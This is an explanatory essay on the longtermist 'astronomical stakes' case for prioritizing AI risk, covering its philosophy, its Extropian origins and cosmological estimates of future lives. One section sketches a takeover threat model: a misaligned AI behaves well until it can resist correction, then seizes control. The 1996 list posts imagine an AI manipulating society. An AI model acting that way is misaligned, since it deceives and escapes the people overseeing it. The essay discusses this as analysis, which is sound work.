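# The astronomical-stakes argument for prioritizing AI risk

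## The argument and the terms it uses

The astronomical-stakes argument is used in moral philosophy to decide which problems deserve the most attention. It starts from the premise that a civilization that survives could last for millions or billions of years, settle other planets and perhaps other galaxies, and support far more people than have ever lived. If that future would be good, losing it would be far worse than any ordinary disaster, and even slightly reducing the chance of losing it seems enormously valuable. Many people who make the argument today apply it above all to artificial intelligence, which they consider the most likely cause of such a loss.

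The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the argument its best-known early form in the journal *Utilitas*. He concluded that standard utilitarians, who want to produce as much welfare as possible, should make the reduction of existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, later built a more careful version on weaker assumptions. Applied to AI and laid out as premises, the argument runs:

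1. The future could be vast.
2. The lives in it could be very good.
3. The value of those lives adds up, and a life counts for no less because it comes later.
4. Extinction, or some other permanent failure, would forfeit that value.
5. AI is a leading source of that risk.
6. Work done now can lower the risk.
7. Expected value should guide priorities.

It follows that reducing the risk from AI should be a top priority or, in stronger versions of the argument, the top priority. Critics have rejected each of the seven steps.

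### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a nuclear war that kills most people is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuild ten thousand years later. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 (estimates collected in Shulman and Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). A world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe, even if no one dies in setting it up. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys rival definitions, which differ, for instance, over whether the thing lost is potential or expected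 value.

*'Longtermism'* (MacAskill 2019) defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. MacAskill had first proposed the word in 2017 for the stronger idea. If a government had a billion dollars to spend, a longtermist would want a fair share of it to go to protecting future generations. A strong longtermist would first ask which options are best for the far future (everything more than about a century away) and would use near-term effects mainly to choose among those. The usual case for longtermism is narrower than these definitions may suggest, since, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) describe it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, it concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

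People can prioritize preventing extinction without being longtermists, and vice versa. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century can work to prevent it purely for the sake of people now alive, and a longtermist might care more about improving political institutions than about preventing extinction.

### Counting future lives

Writers on this subject give their estimates as powers of ten, where the exponent counts the zeros. So 10^10 is ten billion, slightly less than the 11 billion at which the United Nations has projected that world population will level off. 10^50 is 10^40 times as big, though at a glance it looks only about five times as big. Dividing 10^50 by a billion four times leaves 10^14, which is still ten thousand times 10^10. So corrections that would ruin an ordinary estimate hardly matter here. A sceptic who thinks that a figure of 10^50 lives is a trillion times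 too high is still left with an estimate of 10^38.

Much of the upper range depends on digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether copied from a brain or designed from scratch. Greaves and MacAskill take the leading theories in philosophy of mind to support the view that such minds can be conscious. If that view is right, the energy of a single star could sustain far more digital lives than biological ones. Switching from biological to digital lives multiplied Bostrom's 2003 estimate by about 10^16.

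Transhumanism bears more on how good future lives would be. It is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, for example by halting ageing or enlarging memory. Transhumanists use the term "posthumans" for the beings who might result, whose capacities would far exceed those of any present human. A transhumanist can hope for future lives much better than any life today, but the argument does not require lives that good. Bostrom assumed only that future lives would be worth living, and he gave a separate estimate for a future with only biological people.

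These lives matter to the argument only if their absence counts as a loss. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. A world of twenty billion happy people is then twice as good as a world of ten billion equally happy people, so preventing the additional ten billion from existing would lose half the value. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of the additional ten billion makes no one worse off. Extinction would still be terrible on this view because of what it would do to the people it killed. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would cut an average of about 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He wrote that someone who holds a person-affecting view and expects no present person to live to enjoy the cosmic future should regard the risk as "a very important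 but not completely dominating concern".

Greaves and MacAskill see a way to avoid this disagreement that applies only to AI. If a hostile AI took over and created a huge population of digital minds, many future beings would exist with or without the takeover, and the difference would be in how well they fare. That difference matters on most views about population, including some person-affecting ones, but not on the strictest person-affecting views, which rule out comparing outcomes that contain different people.

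The other half of the third premise concerns time. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Economists often discount future benefits instead, reducing their value by some percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, and a life ten thousand years from now for about 10^-43 as much. Bostrom thought that his conclusion could still hold with some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate would defeat theirs, and the arithmetic bears this out for a constant yearly rate. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later. Economists are divided, with 38% of the specialists in one survey endorsing a zero rate.

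### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A plan with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of 10 lives saved. By this measure, the first plan ranks above one that is certain to save 5 lives.

When possible outcomes differ by many powers of ten, a small chance of a very large future can raise the expected value by a much greater factor than substantial pessimism lowers it. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, the best guess is that 10 billion people will live in each century for a million years, or 10^14 lives in total. Adding a 50% chance that there will be no future people halves the expected number. Adding instead a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it a hundredfold. Someone who always maximizes expected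 value will therefore give up sure goods for tiny chances of much larger ones, which decision theorists call fanaticism.

The last premise includes an unstated step from "best" to "should". Having the highest expected value shows at most that an option is best, and many moral theories allow people to do less than the best, or forbid some ways of achieving it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, such permissions and prohibitions lose most of their force. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this claim the Stakes Principle and argues that there are strong grounds to reject it.

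### How AI could end or divert the human future

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to raise the scores. The scores only approximate what the developers want, and training can leave a system with a goal that nobody intended. Shulman and Thornley cite a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. A system far more capable than any human would be dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once someone switches the system off. Such a system would have reason to behave well until it could resist correction, and then to take control. It might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive but powerless. That second outcome could last as long as civilization does,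 since software can copy itself and does not age.

The likelihood of this is a matter of judgement. Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, compared with 3% for engineered pandemics. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5%.

### Three claims that people often run together

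One claim is that AI could kill everyone now alive. Another is that such a catastrophe would also mean losing an enormous future. A third is that the loss of this future should dominate the choice of priorities. Speakers move between these claims without distinguishing them, and opponents of the third often write as if refuting it also refuted the first.

The claim that AI could kill all eight billion people alive today is about probability and doesn't depend on any view about space settlement or population ethics. Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that advocates were asking listeners to care about the year 30,000 when the danger was to "you and everyone you know". Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe within a century that kills five billion people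 or more. From this they estimate that Americans' average risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1%, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The result depends on the accuracy of Ord's estimates, but if they are even roughly right, governments should spend much more on prevention, as Shulman and Thornley conclude, "even if future generations do not matter at all".

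Whether the same catastrophe would also forfeit an enormous future is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for AI than for asteroids. An asteroid leaves a dead or barely habitable planet. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that AI systems which destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilization and perhaps spread through space themselves. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for everyone alive that leaves the larger future in place. The point has some force against Bostrom's original wording, because the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life" could include that of the machines. A defender of the argument cannot answer Barnett by citing the size of the future alone, and has to explain why the successors' future would be worth much less than ours, perhaps because they would not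 be conscious or because their goals would produce little of value.

The claim about priorities is the one that depends on how much is at stake. Alexander offers an example to separate it from the other claims. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth, with poverty assumed to be a tenth as bad as death. Counting only present people, the options tie, at the equivalent of 100 million deaths each. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born will choose the chance to prevent the war. Alexander thought that real choices of this kind hardly ever arise, so the two ways of counting usually favor the same action. MacAskill replied that this agreement is fragile, because it could end if the field gets more funding or the evidence changes.

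How large the future must be to settle such choices depends on how much the available work can change the risk. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that a billion well-spent dollars would avert 1% of such catastrophes, though they admit that no hard evidence supports figures of this kind. They compare this spending with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and only the eight billion people alive today count, the AI spending saves about 0.008 lives per $100, a third as many as the nets. With Ord's 10% in place of the 0.1%, it saves 0.8, about thirty times as many as the nets, still without counting future people. With the cautious 0.1% and 10^14 future lives, the number that a million more years on Earth would bring, it saves 100 lives per $100.

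The case for giving AI risk high priority therefore does not depend on humanity settling other galaxies. Astronomical estimates of the future population are needed when the achievable change in risk is minute. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of searching for the last undetected asteroids more than ten kilometres across. On their figures, the search saves 0.00003 lives per $100 if the future holds 10^14 people and 300,000 if it holds 10^24. Such estimates are also needed for the most sweeping claim about priorities, that reducing the risk by any amount, however small, matters more than nearly anything that could be done for people alive now.

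## How visions of space settlement became an argument about extinction

The argument draws on two largely separate groups of twentieth-century writers. Physicists, engineers and futurists described what a civilization could do with the energy of the stars. People worried about nuclear war asked how much worse it would be to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in 2002, after some years of posting to a mailing list whose members discussed both planet-sized computers and AI that might wipe out humanity.

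### Visions of a populated universe

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people building hollow globes about ten miles across out of asteroids, living in them, and eventually taking them to other stars. He expected people to replace most of the body with machinery, keep the brain alive in a case, and join brains together into compound minds. He also thought that stars waste their energy, and that intelligent beings would one day greatly prolong the life of the universe by turning them into efficient engines. Bostrom opened his 2003 paper with much the same complaint about wasted starlight. But Bernal wrote about harnessing the stars as something to look forward to, and he did not ask how many people the wasted energy might have supported.

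Freeman Dyson, also a physicist, suggested a way to look for aliens in *Science* in 1960. He reasoned that a growing industrial society would eventually want all of its star's light, and might take apart a planet the size of Jupiter to build a structure around the star to capture it. Growth of 1% a year multiplies population and industry by a trillion in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Such a structure would give off heat, and Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* quotes Dyson's proposal that astronomers therefore search for infrared sources as well as radio signals.

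Two books of the 1980s made the prospects more personal. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought people could use them to settle space cheaply and repair their own ageing cells, but warned that self-copying machines could destroy the living world, by accident or as weapons. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon that scans a living brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the patient's mind runs on a computer. Transhumanists call this uploading. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec expected personal computers to have the raw power of a human mind in less than fifty years.

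Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, recounts a 1993 interview in which Moravec said that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". If machines are our heirs, human extinction does not make the future less valuable. Barnett's "catastrophe of replacement" rests on a similar idea, but Barnett considers the deaths of everyone alive a disaster, while Moravec seemed not to mind them.

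In the physicist Frank Tipler's cosmology, life spreads through the whole universe and steers its final collapse to supply enough energy for unlimited computing. The last minds could then use simulations to bring back everyone who ever lived. This requires a universe that eventually collapses, but in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up.

### What the Extropians added

The Extropians were transhumanists, most of them libertarians, who gathered around the magazine *Extropy*. Its first issue, in 1988, had a print run of 50 copies according to Goertzel, and the email list followed in 1991. Members wanted to live indefinitely, by freezing their brains if necessary, and a cover story in The Observer (1995) introduced British readers to the idea of keeping copies of oneself to restart after a crash. In 1997, one member announced that when he was old and clever enough he would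 build his uploaded mind into the fabric of a galaxy, and asked where he should keep the backup. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (1997) replied in the thread *Galaxy brain problem*, suggesting that memories be stored in durable spheres of matter between the stars.

On the list, "Jupiter brain" meant a planet-sized computer, though nobody was sure who had coined the term. In a thread about its origin, Sandberg (1999) credited Keith Henson's plan to turn Jupiter's mass into computers that would run copies of Henson. Bradbury (1999) replied that the term probably came from Perry Metzger, and Sandberg credited Metzger instead in a paper that December.

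Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) worked out the physical limits on very large computers. A solid diamond computer can grow to a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth, before its own gravity crushes the bonds between its atoms. Light takes about 65 milliseconds to cross a sphere of that size. A processor that switches a billion times a second would complete 65 million steps before a message arrived from the far side, so a very large mind has to be either slow or divided into parts. Sandberg also noted that a being needs fewer resources as software than as a body. Bostrom's larger 2003 estimate, which counts digital lives, rests on the same assumption.

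In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Robert Bradbury wrote that he thought Jupiter brains, or planet-sized computers, were already out of date because an object that size cannot use all of a star's power without melting. He proposed building nested shells around the star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it, and called the design a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. The nested shells might use 80 to 90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell. He estimated that a Matrioshka brain could do 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking of the entire human population. With six billion people alive in 1999, that is equivalent to at least 6 × 10^24 human minds around one star.

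These numbers came from hobbyists, as Bradbury acknowledged. His long essay *Matrioshka Brains* included a notice that nobody had peer-reviewed it and that readers should believe it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate. He also measured capacity in thought, often picturing one enormous mind. To turn this into a moral argument, somebody had to divide the capacity into separate lives and count each life that never happened as a loss.

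### The list discusses dangerous AI

The fear that machines might supplant humanity is much older than the Extropians. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about catastrophe from AI, begins in 1863. The Extropians' email list discussed the problem in some detail. In August 1996 Peter Voss wrote that philosophy and psychology needed major breakthroughs before AI outsmarted people, so that its makers could give it purposes like their own. Sandberg (1996), replying in the thread *Controlling AI*, doubted that preassigned goals would survive in a flexible system, and preferred to develop AI as an extension of human minds. The economist Robin Hanson trusted law enforcement to handle a violent AI, writing in the thread *Thinking about the future* that "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its kin as well (Hanson 1996).

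On 3 September, Bostrom (1996) replied in that thread that this would work against a moderately clever machine, which someone could switch off, but not against one a million times faster than a brain. Such a machine, he wrote, could manipulate a whole society through suggestions that all seemed reasonable. He thought a single one, if malicious, would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades.

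Three replies came the same day. Hanson agreed that one AI far ahead of the rest of the world would have everyone at its mercy, but expected several AIs of similar ability that could police each other. Clemmensen (1996) thought an AI able to improve itself would need only weeks, not decades, and would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it had the active goal of preserving humanity. Forste (1996) accepted that a superintelligence could destroy humanity but doubted that it would want to, since almost any project it cared about would go better with human cooperation.

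The next day Bostrom replied to Hanson that an AI that redesigned itself might win before anyone else knew there was a contest, and that if progress were slower, later AIs might descend from the first and inherit its values. He listed three ways the first AI could turn out bad: a programming mistake, makers with bad aims, or a discovery by very intelligent beings that killing humans really is for the best. He wondered in brackets whether we should perhaps let it happen in that last case.

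These few emails already contain much of the present debate about AI risk. The people writing about AI danger were worried about being killed, and none of their emails mentions the people who would never live if humanity died out.

### Counting the people who would never live

The astronomer Carl Sagan had made that count thirteen years earlier, in a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and might kill people far from any explosion. He objected to the view that a war that killed everyone was only about ten times worse than one that killed several hundred million, because it left out everyone who would have been born later. He assumed a constant world population, lifetimes of about a century and another ten million years for humanity, which he considered typical of a successful species. That makes 100,000 generations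 of roughly five billion people, or 500 trillion people. By this measure, extinction was about a million times worse than the smaller war.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. If only deaths count, they are right, because the first difference is 99 times as large. Parfit believed the second difference was far greater, because the survivors of a 99% war might rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of history may still be to come. Utilitarians would agree with him because extinction would prevent so much happiness. Parfit thought people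 who care more about science, art and moral progress should agree too, so his comparison doesn't depend entirely on the total view.

Neither comparison needs space travel, let alone uploaded minds. Sagan's figure comes from ordinary people living ordinary lifespans on one planet.

John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) turned from how bad extinction would be to how likely it is. Leslie surveyed the possible causes and, according to Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), put the chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Part of his reason was the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, and that the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the total is the smaller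 number and 1 in 2,000 if it is the larger, so finding yourself among them should multiply the odds of the smaller total by a thousand.

The doomsday argument is a problem for anyone who weighs extinction risk by the size of the future. If one possible future is a thousand times as large as another, the argument makes it a thousand times less probable relative to the smaller one, so the two factors cancel. Bostrom replied in 2002 that the argument might be sound in theory but that humanity's actual situation does not meet some of its conditions.

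### Bostrom's 2002 paper

Bostrom first presented his paper on human extinction in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. Bostrom thanked Hanson and Leslie for their comments. The paper was published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had published Sandberg's paper on Jupiter brains when it was called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

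*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global. Its intensity can be endurable, so that the victims recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, so that it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In Parfit's comparison, the war that kills 99% of people is endurable if the survivors rebuild, but the war that kills everyone is terminal. The World Wars and AIDS are also endurable, and Bostrom called such catastrophes "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that his definition of an existential risk is needlessly strict and pushes historical atrocities into a lesser category.

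Bostrom used transhumanist ideas to define what humanity has to lose. He sorted existential disasters into four classes, of which only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people live on but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", a posthuman world comes about, but it is a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable, such as one run for the benefit of a single uploaded mind. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses what we value. One of his examples of a crunch is a world government that permanently stops technological progress. If the 500 trillion people in Sagan's calculation all lived out their lives under such a government, there would be no loss by Sagan's count, but Bostrom would still consider it an existential catastrophe.

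The paper also reflects the Extropians' personal hopes. Bostrom left open whether a desirable future has to include the people now alive, but observed that if it does, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would count as a disaster, because most of them would be dead.

Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among his "bangs", or sudden extinction disasters, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. He imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bradbury had presented a computer on that scale as something to build, but in Bostrom's example its construction kills everyone. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early because he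 expected it to help with other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. His practical rule, Maxipok, was to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished this from the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction, it is the worst case whatever we do, so following that rule would mean enjoying ourselves while we can.

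The main text states that the loss would be enormous but doesn't estimate the number of future lives. The astronomer Milan Ćirković published an estimate the same year, and Bostrom published his own in 2003.

### Yudkowsky changes his aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was also active on the Extropian list, at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. His essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs do the research, he reasoned, speed should double every two years of their subjective time, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. In calendar time, the first doubling then takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the extrapolated speed is infinite. Yudkowsky did not take the infinity literally, but he did expect minds far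 beyond human understanding.

In 2000, Goertzel described Yudkowsky's plan for a "seed AI", a simple program that would make itself steadily smarter by rewriting its own code, then solve ageing, nanotechnology and other problems. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found that year, asked donors in 2002 whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to cure ageing, used similar arithmetic in 2006. He argued that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so speeding up a cure would save more lives than anything else. Both men wanted to prevent the losses caused by delay.

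In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky explained that haste had seemed safe to him because he took it for granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. This assumption, which he had since disowned, was a more optimistic version of the moral convergence that Bostrom had listed among the dangers in 1996. If an extremely intelligent mind can pursue any goal, the first superintelligence might pursue a worthless one, and hurrying could lose everything he had hoped for. He published a long proposal for "Friendly AI" in 2001, but the institute was still promoting speed in its appeal the following year, and safety became its purpose only over the next few years.

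Other people kept the original enthusiasm. The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Doomers* traces both the people who warn of AI catastrophe and the "accelerationists" who want AI developed faster to the Extropians. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that some of the original members (Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Max More and Natasha Vita-More) met online to debate the future of AI.

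### Is longtermism transhumanism under another name?

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar, and many of its leaders are longtermists. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its longtermist agenda is precisely what Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their circle began to advocate around the turn of the century. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have made a similar but broader charge under the label TESCREAL.

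The study is a doctoral student's draft chapter, which the University of Antwerp issued as a working paper, so its argument is still in progress. Its evidence includes the overlap between the Extropians' stated goals and the projects that the FTX Future Fund, a large effective-altruist funder, wanted to support in 2022. It also includes a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to emphasize safety and fair access to win public support. Gleiberman reads the later focus on existential risk as "inoculation", in which advocates admit a project's dangers early to protect it from attack. The study also cites the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, gave OpenAI in 2017 in the name of safety. In Gleiberman's view, OpenAI then set off an industry-wide race with ChatGPT.

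The moral core of longtermism, however, does not come from the Extropians. Several years before the first issue of *Extropy*, Sagan and Parfit had both argued that extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes, and neither was promoting a technology. Gleiberman's own footnotes cite Parfit and J. J. C. Smart, who in 1973 called it "temporally parochial" to value future generations less, though Gleiberman also finds much of contemporary transhumanism already in Smart. Parfit also influenced the movement directly, since he co-supervised the doctoral thesis of Toby Ord, who went on to help found effective altruism. But Ord also wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 against status quo bias, which bears on human enhancement. He learned from both traditions, and it is probably impossible to say how much he owes to each.

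The archived posts are evidence against the idea that concern for safety began as a tactic. When Bostrom wrote in 1996 that one malicious AI could annihilate humanity, he was writing to fellow enthusiasts, six years before Hughes gave his advice. He had no sceptical public to reassure, and he seems to have believed what he wrote. Organizations may still have found later that it was easier to win support for safety than for immortality, and the grant to OpenAI is a fair example of safety funding helping to build the technology it was meant to guard against.

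Gleiberman is more convincing about what transhumanists added to Parfit and Sagan. They introduced digital minds and star-sized computers, identified AI early as a likely cause of disaster, and counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe in itself. Someone who rejects all of this can still accept Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives. That is five times the 10^14 in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, so on their other assumptions $100 of AI safety work would save 500 lives.

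## Estimating the reachable universe and the lives it could hold

An estimate for a civilization that settles space and runs minds on computers needs a longer chain of inputs than Sagan's did:

- minds running at once = stars reached × power per star × computation per unit of energy ÷ computing speed of one mind
- total lives = minds running at once × duration ÷ length of a life

The estimate for biological people uses the population that one star can support in place of everything after "stars reached" in the first line. Because the terms are multiplied, an input that is a thousand times too high makes the total a thousand times too high. Astronomy puts fairly firm limits on the number of stars, but the other inputs depend on technology that nobody has built.

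### Why cosmic expansion limits reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the space between such groups of galaxies is expanding. Cosmologists therefore often give distances on a map of today's universe. A traveller at constant speed crosses less of this map each year, because a light year is a smaller fraction of a larger universe.

Cosmologists' standard model, called ΛCDM, attributes the accelerating expansion to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space at constant density. On this model, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, light leaving Earth today would cover 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years, then half that in the next 12 billion, and so on, never getting past 17.3 billion light years. Distances are now doubling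 slightly faster than this, so the actual limit is a little lower. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years. If the expansion were slowing down, light could eventually reach any galaxy.

Ord calls the region inside the limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it. We can see them because their light left them long ago, but nothing we send now will ever reach them.

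Spacecraft are slower than light. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed gets that fraction of the distance, and the number of galaxies in range goes with the cube of the distance. So half of light speed gives access to an eighth of the galaxies, and a tenth of light speed to a thousandth. Keeping up the speed takes repeated boosts, because the expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated the reach of probes that coast the whole way:

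| Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Distance reached (billion light years) | Galaxies in range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

With regular boosts, the slowest of these probes would get about twice as far.

A traveler who intends to return can't go as far. According to *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, a rocket could reach a galaxy at redshift 1.7 on a one-way trip, but only one at redshift 0.65 if it has to return (a higher redshift means a more distant galaxy). Expansion also limits communication. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that if settlers travel at nearly the speed of light, signals from seven-eighths of the volume they settle will never reach home. If they travel at 26% of light speed, the share is half.

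The total view counts lives in other galaxies the same as any others. But a civilization that cared only about its home galaxy would have no reason to settle other galaxies, so the largest estimates assume some other motive. Olson suggests that expansion would continue if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, even if its values had drifted far from the founders' values.

### What a late departure costs

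The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year. Ord calculates that about three galaxies a year pass out of reach on average. That is thousands of stars every second, but each year's loss is only about one part in five billion of what remains. A delay of 10 million years would lose 0.2% of the reachable galaxies, a delay of a billion years about 20%, and a delay of 10 billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable. These proportions hardly change with the speed of the spacecraft.

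All these figures assume that dark energy is constant, and there is now some evidence that it isn't. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has measured the distances to more than 20 million galaxies. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that these measurements, combined with observations of supernovae and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, give "3σ to 4σ" evidence for varying dark energy. If dark energy were constant, random error would produce a 3σ discrepancy about 1 time in 370 and a 4σ discrepancy about 1 time in 16,000. The same paper gives a reason for caution about the formula behind this result, which implies that dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared, and that we happen to live shortly afterwards.

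Later work has not settled the matter. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that no single dataset accounts for the signal, though its strength depends on the choice of data and methods. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy* (2026), Macpherson and Valogiannis simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe that, on average, fits constant dark energy well. One of the observers inferred varying dark energy much like DESI's.

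As long as the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord's limit changes only slightly. If the acceleration ends, far more galaxies might come within reach, but there might also be less time to use them. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) tested one model in which dark energy decays, and found that the data favoured, at 93.8%, a future that may end in the universe's collapse. So the new evidence makes the size estimates less certain without clearly making them larger or smaller.

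### Could anyone make the journey?

Armstrong and Sandberg asked what resources it would take to send probes to every galaxy in range. Their probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. They based this mass partly on a comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into oak trees that produce more acorns. A probe launched at 80% of light speed also needs a fusion rocket to slow down on arrival, which brings its launch mass to 15 tonnes.

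To power the launch, machines would take Mercury apart and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Each new collector would provide energy for more mining, so the work would take only about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers would then fire two probes at each of 762 million galaxies, giving the probes a total of 1.4 × 10^30 joules of kinetic energy. If the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power and the launchers lose half of that, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch them all. On arrival, each probe would build collectors around a star and send copies of itself to the rest of the galaxy.

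The six-hour figure covers only the energy for the launch and depends on using the 30-gram replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, the upper bound the paper takes from a 1980 design, the launch takes 11,400 years. That is still very short compared with the journey, so energy is unlikely to prevent settlement. The engineering is much less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task. Ord points out that the craft would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies and still brake and found a settlement. Intergalactic settlement appears to be compatible with known physics, but it's hard to say how likely it is.

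### From stars to lives

Bostrom's 2003 calculation covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that a planet-sized computer at each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second:

- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second
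- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 minds at once

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29.

Bostrom assumed that an average star could support 10^10 biological people. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 of them at a time, and each second of delay in colonizing it would lose over 10^13 potential lives. The digital population is 10^15 times as large as the biological one, though the rounded figures per second make the ratio look like 10^16.

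This difference comes more from the power available to the computers than from their efficiency. If all the Sun's power went to the 10^25 minds that Bostrom allots to each star, each would get about 38 watts. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts a human brain's consumption at about 20 watts, so Bostrom's computers are no more efficient than brains. But they use the star's whole output, and the Sun gives off about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth.

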